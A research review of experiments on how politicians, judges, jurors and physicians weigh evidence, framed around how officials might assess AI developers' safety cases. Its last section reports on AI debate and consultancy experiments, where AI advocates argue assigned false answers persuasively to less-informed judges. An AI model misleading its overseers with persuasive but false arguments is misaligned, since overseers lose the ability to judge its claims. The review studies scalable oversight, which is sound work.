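Public bodies often have to explain their decisions. Earlier studies had found that having to give reasons reduces several biases in ordinary people, and an experiment with 889 Danish councillors, also from late 2014, tested whether it does the same for politicians. The councillors compared two suppliers of elder care with satisfaction rates of 83% and 75%. The researchers told some of them beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who preferred the other supplier. A sample of 2,109 citizens did the same task in 2016.

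The table gives the estimates for people with the strongest views. The last two columns are calculated from the others. Sensitivity here means how often people chose the supplier they favoured when it was better, minus how often they chose it when it was worse.

| Group | Correct when the figures suited them | Correct when they didn't | Sensitivity | Chose their favoured side overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
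| Councillors, no reasons required | 92% | 57% | 49 points | 68% |
| Councillors, reasons required | 98% | 44% | 42 points | 77% |
| Citizens, no reasons required | 83% | 32% | 15 points | 76% |
| Citizens, reasons required | 81% | 47% | 28 points | 67% |

Having to give reasons made the councillors more biased and the citizens less biased, although the evidence for the citizens' improvement was weak (*p* = 0.09). The councillors' sensitivity fell by only 7 points. Their tendency to choose their favoured side, whether or not it was better, increased by more. A polished presentation can similarly raise approvals of both sound and unsound safety cases.

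Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors in 2016, the researchers measured how long they kept information about two schools open on a screen. Councillors who had to give reasons spent an average of 29.3 seconds on it, compared with 24.3 seconds for the rest. Under the elaboration likelihood model, the extra thought should have helped, but some of it may have gone into preparing to defend their answers.

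The results by length of service fit this explanation. Councillors with five or more years in office accounted for the increase in bias, while newly elected ones showed none. The experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them and to bring up local conditions, such as the staff's education, when they didn't. These patterns are only suggestive, because the researchers looked for them after the fact.

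The kind of explanation politicians have to give probably matters too. These councillors had to persuade an opponent, and nobody was going to check their arithmetic. In a 2015 experiment, Nyhan and Reifler sent US state legislators letters about the reputational and electoral risks of making false statements. Fact-checkers were less likely to rate those legislators negatively afterwards. A legislator who expects someone to check a factual claim may therefore behave differently from one who expects a debate, although the two experiments measured different things.

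### What a click measures

Legislators also have to notice an argument before they can judge it. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets their attention on AI policy. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet, and others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics.

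Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and narratives raised it by 34%. They interpret the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the plain email (an invented figure), 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the narrative. Emphasizing competition rather than ethics made no difference.

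In a later article about the experiment, Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment measured only attention. A legislator may click on a fact sheet because she agrees with it, doubts it or has never heard of the subject, and in many offices an assistant may do the clicking. The experiment also had no unsound version of the fact sheet, so even if every office had read and believed the material, the results would not show whether legislators can tell good evidence about AI from bad.

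Attention still matters because it affects whose case legislators hear. A developer with a good story about curing diseases may get a meeting at least as easily as a critic with a careful analysis. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage with either kind of message. Legislators in those states may also have had the least background for judging what they read.

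### Whom legislators want to hear from

The Danish labels mattered because councillors already disagreed about public and private suppliers. A company's name on a safety case could have a similar effect if politicians disagree about how far to trust companies. A survey reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) suggests they do. It went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. About a third of the respondents were Democrats, so percentages for that party are based on roughly 43 people.

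Legislators in both parties were worried about AI. Overall, 65% preferred to start regulating it immediately, 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, and 45% supported requiring companies to perform risk assessments for certain AI products. Support for risk assessments did not differ significantly between the parties, but 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

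Jacobson and colleagues also had the legislators rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans placed private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The parties were closer on academics, whom both ranked second on average for ethical and social questions. Republicans may therefore initially give more weight to a developer's safety case, while legislators from both parties might listen to an academic review. The researchers didn't ask anyone to assess an argument, so the survey can't show whether legislators would also interpret the same evidence differently.

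Two Colorado bills give some support to the idea about academics. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes to it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it attracted some Republican votes. But the second bill concerned police and schools instead of private insurers, which alone could explain the difference.

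### Mayors who changed their minds

Experiments in Brazil gave more favourable results. For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, at meetings of a national association of municipalities. They asked each official to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise children's cognitive scores in the official's municipality. They then offered the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, describing each trial by its location and number of participants.

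The officials wanted this information. They could pay for it with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth very roughly $36. When they learned a result, they gave it about one-third of the weight in their new estimate and kept two-thirds on their old one. An official who had expected an effect of 0.4 standard deviations and saw a trial that found 0.1 would thus typically move to about 0.3. (Most officials received the result free, and their responses were similar, so the pattern doesn't come only from people who were eager to buy.)

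Hjort and colleagues tested for confirmation bias and found none. Officials with above-average expectations did not give extra weight to even higher results, nor did those with low expectations give extra weight to even lower ones. If anything, the estimate suggested that they gave such results less weight. Officials also gave no more weight to good news than to bad news, although the test for the larger trials was imprecise.

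The officials also paid some attention to the quality of the evidence, giving more weight to larger trials, but they probably adjusted too little. The Colombian trial had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under simple assumptions, the weight officials put on the trial relative to their old belief should also have been 10.9 times as high, but it was only 1.8 times as high. For the two American trials, this relative weight should have differed by a factor of 37.9 but differed by a factor of 5.4. Responses also varied a lot around these averages. About 28% of officials did not change their estimates at all, and 15% moved in the wrong direction, though some of this may be rounding, since they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

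A second experiment measured whether mayors acted on research findings. At a convention in 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about taxpayer reminder letters, which several trials had found to increase payment. About 38% attended. When the researchers contacted the municipalities 15–24 months later, 32% of those in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points, or about 4 points averaged across all the invited mayors.

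This is strong evidence that research can change what politicians do, and it is more realistic than a survey on fictitious schools. But the letters were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously partisan, so mayors had little reason to resist the evidence. The Danish experiments used a dispute in which councillors had already taken sides. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if politicians read evidence fairly well until it bears on a public commitment. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. Since the advice was sound, a mayor who believes every confident presenter would have made the same decision as a mayor who understood the trials.

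### Good news and wide margins of error

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at how people handle uncertainty. Their 400 participants came mainly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, none taking part as elected politicians, and the rest were development-agency staff or researchers. Participants used sliders to show how likely they thought different effects of a school programme were, so the experiment recorded their confidence as well as their best guess.

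Vivalt and Coville then showed the participants hypothetical new results, randomly made better or worse than each participant had expected. Some of the results had narrow confidence intervals (ranges that indicate how precise an estimate is), some had wide ones and some had none. Participants changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad news, and they distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. Together, these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfectly rational person with the same starting beliefs would. The participants also became overconfident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than it should have been.

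The government officials had expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how they responded to new results. A technical background apparently made the researchers' starting beliefs more cautious without making them noticeably better at updating those beliefs. This weakens the case for solving the problem by adding an expert to the committee, though spotting a flaw in a safety case is a different skill from weighing two bar charts.

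People responded more appropriately to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. A safety case that states "the model failed 40 times out of 40" may therefore help a lay reader more than one that gives only an upper bound of 7%, although ideally it would give both. Vivalt and Coville add that training in statistics and decision aids like those Toma and Bell tested in 2023 have had some success in improving officials' use of evidence. Such aids can help officials respond more to the size of a programme's impact, but they work on figures that officials already have.

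### From small tables to safety cases

These tasks resemble reading a safety case in some ways. Most participants had some real influence over policy, and many had to draw a conclusion from numbers that are easy to misread. The questions in the Danish experiments also had right answers, so they measured judgement as well as persuasion. Their results suggest that a legislator who strongly favours or opposes AI development could misread even a simple test result, if a developer's name affects readers as the labels did.

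None of the tasks involved a long technical argument. The councillors had everything they needed in a small table, whereas someone reading about the 40 failed attempts has to notice what is missing. Preferences may have more influence when the reasoning is harder to follow, but a minister also has staff to help and more than half a minute to decide. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

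The experiments also lacked a party with money at stake. The Danish suppliers were fictitious, and in Brazil the information came from universities and a trusted association that gained nothing from its acceptance. A developer's commercial interest might make politicians more suspicious, or its lobbyists might make the case more persuasive. Hjort and colleagues note that politicians may respond differently to other sources. No one in these experiments chose the evidence to win approval, and there was no opponent trying to expose its flaws.

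## Experiments with judges, jurors and paid experts

In court, unlike in the experiments with politicians, the parties choose their evidence in order to win, and their opponents try to expose its flaws. A judge or jury, usually without scientific training, listens to an expert paid by one side and then makes a binding decision. In *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, Hans and Saks (2018) call it a paradox that the people who must evaluate expert testimony know less about the subject than the experts do.

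Expert witnesses can favour the party that hired them without lying. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, describes "adversarial allegiance", their tendency to read evidence in that party's favour. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about people who write safety cases. Since the 1990s, psychologists have planted flaws in an imaginary expert's research and checked whether judges, lawyers and jurors notice. This lets them measure how sensitive people are to the quality of the research, as well as how much it persuades them.

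### The Daubert rule

The US Supreme Court set the present rule for scientific evidence in federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a lawsuit over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Until then, many judges had used a 1923 test and admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. *Daubert* requires judges to decide for themselves whether the evidence is relevant and reliable. The Court suggested that they consider whether a test could prove the theory false, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether scientists generally accept it.

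The justices thought judges could do this. They also expected the rest of the trial to limit the damage if a judge let in bad science. The other side could cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the judge would instruct the jurors on the burden of proof. The rule therefore relies on judges recognising a flawed study, or on jurors recognising it with help.

### Judges who could not tell the difference

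Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave Florida state judges a summary of a workplace sexual harassment case. The plaintiff wanted to call a psychologist who had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one that lacked a control group (people who had not seen the material), contained a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or allowed experimenter bias (the researchers' expectations could affect the result).

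The table shows how many judges would have admitted the testimony and their sensitivity to each flaw.

| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | |
| No control group | 11% | 6 points |
| Confound | 17% | 0 points |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | −7 points |

Averaged over the three flaws, the judges' sensitivity was about zero, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal didn't affect their decisions either. The judges were strict, but they excluded good and bad research alike.

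They seem to have cared about quality, since their decisions correlated with how valid they thought the study was. But those impressions had little to do with the planted flaws, which they rarely mentioned when they gave their reasons.

*Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, from Palo Alto University, describes a newer experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019) that used a different kind of evidence, a psychologist's test of someone's intelligence. The researchers varied whether the test was reliable and whether the psychologist knew what result to expect. Neither feature affected the decisions of 111 judges. These judges were much less strict than the Florida judges and admitted flawed evidence at high rates, but both groups showed little or no sensitivity to the quality of the evidence.

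Judges may not realise they have this problem. In a national survey that Chorn and Kovera cite, 91% of state trial judges approved of their role as gatekeepers, and 52% thought their education had prepared them for it. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and 4% understood error rates.

Lawyers could in principle point out the flaws in an expert's study. Kovera and two colleagues gave attorneys the same harassment case and asked what they would do if the other side offered this expert. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, she reports that 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. They also planned to question the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. If a lawyer objects to every expert, the objection gives the judge no information. Objections from a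 critic whose job is to oppose every safety case would be equally uninformative, unless the decision-maker could judge the details of the criticism.

Weak screening can also do harm by giving evidence credibility. *The Gatekeeper Effect* reports that people were less critical of expert evidence, and more persuaded by it, when they encountered it in a trial than elsewhere. Telling them that a judge had evaluated the evidence made no further difference, presumably because they had already assumed it. A legislator might make a similar assumption about a safety case that has passed through a regulator's office.

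### Jurors and the missing control group

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, tested 248 people who were eligible for jury service. They read about a harassment case in which the expert had shown men either sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman who didn't know which kind a man had seen then interviewed him. The researchers planted one of three flaws in some versions:

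- With no control group, every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was no way to tell whether these had changed anyone's behaviour.
- With the confound, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference might have come from the interviewers.
- With experimenter bias, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen and might have treated him accordingly.

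The jurors gave the evidence and the expert lower ratings only when the control group was missing. Even then, their verdicts didn't change.

In McAuliff and Duckworth's *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people read about a child abuse trial. This time the expert testified for the defence, describing a study of how suggestive questions affect children's memories. Participants again rated the study lower when it lacked a control group but not when it had other flaws, and no flaw affected their verdicts.

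McAuliff and Duckworth also checked whether the jurors had taken in the flawed details, and between 86% and 93% had. For example, 90% of those who read about the biased interviewer correctly reported that she knew what the study was supposed to find. They apparently didn't see why this mattered. Similarly, the invented developer from the opening example could disclose that it ran five batches of 40 attempts and presented the best one, and a lay reader might remember this without realising that it weakens the claim.

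These results may make jurors look slightly worse than they are. Their ratings of the confounded and biased studies didn't differ significantly from their ratings of either the sound study or the study without a control group. The experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so jurors may have had small doubts that it missed. The unchanged verdicts are also ambiguous. Jurors had testimony from the child, her stepfather and a police officer, so they could sensibly have dismissed the expert and reached the same verdict. A decision-maker who dismisses a safety case has much less other evidence to use.

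In another experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only jurors who enjoyed effortful thinking took a missing control group into account, which fits the elaboration likelihood model.

### Credentials, publication and a good explanation

Jurors who can't judge the research may judge the expert instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which the plaintiff said that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His expert had either impressive or modest credentials and gave the same evidence in either plain language or jargon. For example, he described the effect of PCBs on animals as liver disease in the plain version and "hepatomegalocytosis" in the other. The defendant company's expert always had impressive credentials and used jargon.

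| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, impressive credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Credentials made a large difference when the expert used jargon, but no significant difference when he spoke plainly. The expert with impressive credentials was also more convincing when he was harder to understand, a result Cooper and colleagues had not predicted and could not fully explain. If that result is right, a famous developer might gain by making its safety case hard to read.

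But the verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. Judging by the group sizes, when the experts used jargon, the impressive one persuaded 11 of 12 jurors and the modest one about 10 of 16. A standard exact test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, whereas the paper reports 0.001. The probability estimates in the last column are better evidence, although they come from the same few jurors. The experiment also had no unsound version of the testimony, so it measured how persuasive the testimony was, not whether jurors could tell sound testimony from unsound.

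*Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), a later and more elaborate test, raised a similar concern about how jurors weigh forensic evidence such as fingerprints and bite marks. The examiner's background and experience strongly and consistently affected their judgments. Whether anyone had scientifically tested the method had a limited effect online and none in a realistic jury simulation. Someone who judged a safety case this way would give more weight to the laboratory's reputation than to whether its tests can detect danger.

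More recent work suggests that a degree has little influence by itself. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors, who heard an expert explain DNA evidence from a touched object. The researchers varied the expert's education, gender and contact with the evidence, and none of these consistently affected verdicts. The only consistent predictor of verdicts was how satisfying jurors found the explanation. The older experiments often varied several things at once, such as degrees, jobs and publications, which may partly explain why their results differ.

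An explanation, unlike a diploma, is part of the argument, but jurors can feel satisfied by one without knowing whether it is correct. A clear explanation could therefore help a confident engineer with an unsound safety case as much as one with a sound case.

Publication has an even less consistent effect. In a 1999 experiment, mock jurors thought better of a published study and trusted its author more, but a later experiment didn't replicate this. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, publication mattered only when the study had no control group. It then made the defendant look more guilty, even though the defense had called the expert. McAuliff and Duckworth doubt that this result is robust.

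### Cross-examination

Cross-examination sometimes helps jurors spot flawed evidence, depending on the flaw. In a 2015 experiment by Austin and Kovera, an informed cross-examination helped mock jurors recognise the problem with a missing control group, but not with a study that measured the wrong thing. Cross-examination also didn't help mock jurors recognise flawed intelligence tests in Chorn and Kovera's experiment.

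The expert in that last case told the jury that good tests must be valid and reliable. Under cross-examination, she then admitted that her result might be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. This still didn't help the 192 mock jurors evaluate the test. Chorn and Kovera wondered what more a lawyer could have done within the limits of a cross-examination.

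Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, got better results when jurors chose between two experts, one with strong research and one with weak. All the jurors heard the lawyers question the experts' credentials and similar matters, and half also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker research. That half were more likely to side with the expert with the stronger research, because they were more aware of the difference in quality.

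Salerno and colleagues' result shows that jurors can use an accurate criticism, but the lawyer in this experiment attacked only research that really was weak, so it didn't test whether jurors can tell an accurate criticism from a misleading one. A developer's lawyer could attack a good critic just as skilfully, and the attorneys in Kovera's experiments were as ready to question sound research as flawed research.

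### An opposing expert

Economists who favour paid advocates on both sides assume that the decision-maker can use what each side finds. In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, a defence expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Mock jurors who heard an opposing expert criticise the research mostly became more suspicious, trusting the defence expert less even when the research was sound.

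Kovera attributes this to two rules of thumb. When experts disagree, jurors conclude that the experts are hired guns and that scientists have no consensus on the question. Neither conclusion depends on which expert is right, so the same kind of suspicion would make a decision-maker stricter about safety cases but no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the opposing expert helped at all. Chorn and Kovera say the expert made jurors slightly more sensitive to missing control groups. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reports that jurors distinguished high-quality from low-quality evidence, but she also reports that the opposing expert didn't make them more aware of the flaws.

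How an opponent presents criticism may matter more than whether there is an opponent. In 2015, Jones and Kovera had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and how it undermined the conclusion. This did make jurors better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence. For the 40 failed attempts, a critic might draw five rows of results, circle the one the developer reported and explain how often that row would look clean by luck.

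Hans describes newer experiments showing that rebuttals can be powerful. In a 2021 experiment by Mitchell and Garrett, a defence expert neutralised the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor for a definite judgement or that it excluded the defendant. Discussing the method's error rates was less effective. A 2024 experiment on firearms evidence found that testimony about the limits of the research did reduce the prosecution expert's influence. These results concern how much jurors believed the original expert, so they don't establish whether a rebuttal would weaken good evidence less than bad evidence.

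Jurors can also be misled when no opposing expert testifies. Hans recounts an asbestos trial in which the plaintiffs' expert said their lung disease was progressive. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, and the jury awarded damages as though every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected.

Some courts in Australia and Canada now have the opposing experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. The experts then testify together about the disagreements and question each other. This could reduce jurors' impression that experts dispute everything. Kovera's group set out to test whether the procedure improves decisions, but her description of the work gives no results.

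### Teaching people about research methods

In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges with scientific training were somewhat more discriminating than those without it. They rated the sound study higher and the one with a confound lower, so they weren't simply more sceptical. Training made no difference to how judges rated the study without a control group or the one with possible experimenter bias. The judges already had their training before the experiment, however, and those who choose to study science may differ in other ways from those who don't.

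*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without doctorates. Participants read short summaries of memory research that pointed towards a suspect's innocence. Both groups put more trust in studies with about 1,000 participants than in those with about 10. People with doctorates also had more confidence in replications and in meta-analyses (which combine many studies) than in single studies, while people without doctorates did not.

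Neither group gave extra credit for preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. Even highly educated readers apparently failed to reward one of the few visible protections against hidden results. In a safety case, a public plan makes it harder to run several batches of tests and report only the best. Wiechert and colleagues point out, however, that a plan can be vague or researchers can ignore it.

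None of these features affected how guilty people thought the suspect was. Participants could recognise better research and still not use it in their decision. The task was artificial, with brief summaries and no real trial, but the same gap between ratings and verdicts appeared in the juror experiments.

Koehler (1993) found in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* that even practising scientists and advanced graduate students rated research more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. A short course might teach legislators to look for a control group, but they would probably still look less often in studies whose conclusions they liked.

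### Deliberation

Most of these experiments tested individuals, but juries, commissions and legislative committees discuss evidence before they decide. *Science in the Jury Box* reports that mock jurors understood mitochondrial DNA evidence better after deliberating. Hans, who worked on that experiment, adds that jurors with less formal education gained the most.

Understanding the evidence better doesn't guarantee a better decision, because the jurors who understand it still have to persuade the others. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, jurors who favoured the stronger research were more persuasive when more of their comments concerned the experts' credentials and similar matters, and their groups were then more likely to reach the right verdict. Such comments are weak reasons for a verdict, but here they helped jurors who had already recognised the better research to win over the rest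 of the group.

Deliberation is less likely to correct a group that starts out wrong. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, which suggest that the majority on the first ballot prevails about nine times in ten. Deliberation therefore tends to strengthen whatever most members already think. Suppose each of five commissioners has an independent 60% chance of judging a safety case correctly. The majority on the first vote is then right about 68% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the figure falls to 32%, so the group does worse than any member would alone. Misleading presentations make the second situation more likely, because they push everyone in the same direction.

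### When everyone knows who is paying

A simple remedy for a developer's bias would be to tell readers about it, and jurors do react to information about an expert's pay. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *The “Hired Gun” Effect*, found that people saw experts as hired guns if they testified often and for high fees. According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded the research, pay and credentials had more influence when the testimony was complex. Jurors may therefore rely more on the fee when the evidence is hard to understand.

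Physicians react to funding too, even though they have more relevant training. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of trials of invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or didn't mention one. The physicians distinguished between rigorous and poor trials, but they also trusted industry-funded trials less at every level of rigour. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the NIH had.

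So the physicians were sensitive to quality, but disclosure also made them trust trials less, whatever their quality. This distrust could be reasonable, because a company can hide unfavourable trials or choose an easy comparison, and the summary of a rigorous trial wouldn't necessarily reveal this. But if a company has done everything properly, the same distrust might keep a good drug from patients.

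Disclosure can also change how the interested party behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisers with a reason to exaggerate had to disclose it, they exaggerated more. The estimators discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

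As a hypothetical example, suppose disclosure leads an adviser to raise the advice by an extra $4, and the listener subtracts only an extra $2. The listener's estimate is then $2 higher than it would have been without the disclosure. The advisers may have been trying to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

Advisers in this experiment could give any figure they liked. A developer that has to attach test logs has less freedom to exaggerate, although it still chooses the tests and the wording. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help if it also gives readers information they can act on, such as how many tests the developer ran and who designed them.

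### From mock trials to real ones

In most of these experiments, the jurors' decisions had no real consequences. Jurors often read a summary instead of watching witnesses, and many never discussed the case with anyone. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, reviewed studies that compared different kinds of mock jurors or different ways of presenting a trial, and found few consistent differences. This makes it less likely that written summaries alone explain the poor results. In some ways, reading should have made the task easier, since jurors could reread the expert's study as often as they liked.

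A more serious limitation is that much of the evidence on planted flaws comes from Kovera and her collaborators, who used the same harassment case in several experiments. Their results were similar for judges, lawyers and jurors, and in a few other kinds of case, but nearly all concern psychological research. Lay people may find engineers' arguments about rare accidents harder to follow, or they may spot the flaws in them more easily.

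Studies of real juries are more encouraging. Shari Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. In recordings of the deliberations, jurors who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence. Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials and judged the verdict highly or moderately defensible in 11. Hans concludes from this and other research that wrong verdicts caused by misunderstood evidence appear infrequent.

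That conclusion rests on less objective measures than whether people spot a flaw planted in a study. Juries also decide whom to believe about ordinary facts, so they may reach a defensible verdict even when they misread the science. Hans also cites a long record of judges agreeing with juries, in about 78% of cases in the best-known study. But in the experiments, judges did no better than jurors at spotting flawed research, so they could agree with juries and both be wrong about the science.

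The Arizona jurors, unlike the mock jurors, could also ask the expert questions. Officials who review a safety case can usually also demand another test before they decide.

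## Experiments with one advocate and with two

In the court experiments, the opposing side usually got only a brief cross-examination or rebuttal. AI safety researchers have more directly compared an advocate arguing alone with one arguing against an equally able opponent, in both cases before a less informed judge. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do, but an official judging a safety case is in much the same position.

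### The two formats

In consultancy, one advocate argues for one of two possible answers, and the judge can usually ask questions before choosing. In debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers over a few rounds. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still see whose claims held up against the other advocate's objections.

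Consultancy resembles a developer presenting a safety case unopposed. The advocate knows more than the judge, wants a particular answer and decides what to mention. The judge can ask about anything the advocate omits, but has to think of the question.

There is one important mismatch. In most versions, the experimenters give the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so that a judge who always trusts the consultant does no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows what share of developers' safety cases are unsound, and it could be far from half. A judge's accuracy in these experiments therefore says little about how accurate an official would be. Sensitivity is more useful, and it is easy to calculate when half the consultants are right:

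accuracy = ½ × (acceptance when right) + ½ × (1 − acceptance when wrong) = ½ + ½ × sensitivity

An accuracy of 60% thus means a sensitivity of 20 points. The same conversion works for debate, where a judge who sides with the correct advocate 60% of the time sides with the wrong one the other 40%.

### When a second advocate helped

Early results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the advocates read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up in 2024 with AI models as advocates, and human judges were up to 88% accurate.

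The hidden text seems to matter a great deal. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on many kinds of task and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the advocates had no private information. When advocates do have private information, an opponent can quote the sentence that a misleading advocate left out. In the case of the 40 failed attempts, a critic with the developer's test records could point to the other four batches.

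But both advocates in these experiments had the text. A critic who sees only what the developer has published has much less to quote, and the results don't show how much of debate's advantage would remain in that case.

Khan and colleagues also varied the skill of the advocates. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges agreed more with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate because the consultants were wrong half the time. In debates, where an opponent answered each advocate, more persuasive advocates made the judges more accurate.

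### Ten technical topics

The experiments by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, come closer to the position of a lay official, because the judges had to assess technical claims and the advocates had no secret text. People recruited online made 507 judgements on ten topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 played every advocate.

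Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and chose again. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and concluded that they weren't viable. The advocate for the false statement argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The opposing advocate pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who heard only the first advocate would have had to remember Concorde without help.

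Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged among 80 people, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The debate group started ten points less accurate than the other group, so it had more room to improve, which makes the two harder to compare. It helps to separate people who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

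| Format | Started wrong, switched to right | Started right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

The consultant changed many minds, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Debate corrected a similar share of mistakes and caused far fewer new ones. If the debate group had started with half its answers right and switched at the same rates, about 62% of its final answers would have been right. So the low starting point doesn't seem to explain debate's advantage, although the numbers are small.

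Final accuracy was still modest, with 53 of 92 answers right (a sensitivity of about 15 points). People who were only guessing would score at least that far from half about 18% of the time. Chance could also explain the difference between the two groups' final scores (a simple test gives *p* ≈ 0.25). The change within the debate group is better evidence for debate. Even after the debate, people who had started with a false general belief about the topic were right only 44% of the time.

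Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68. An official may therefore feel much surer after a developer's briefing without being any better able to judge whether the safety case is sound.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists verify them. At least one seems contestable, since they classed people as misinformed for doubting that 3D printing had already enabled the fabrication of human organs. Errors like this would add noise to the results for both formats and might make judges look worse than they were.

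### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also looked at group decisions. They sorted individual answers into 72 sets of three, each from people who had read the same debate, and counted the majority answer in each set as the group's decision. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the human experiments.

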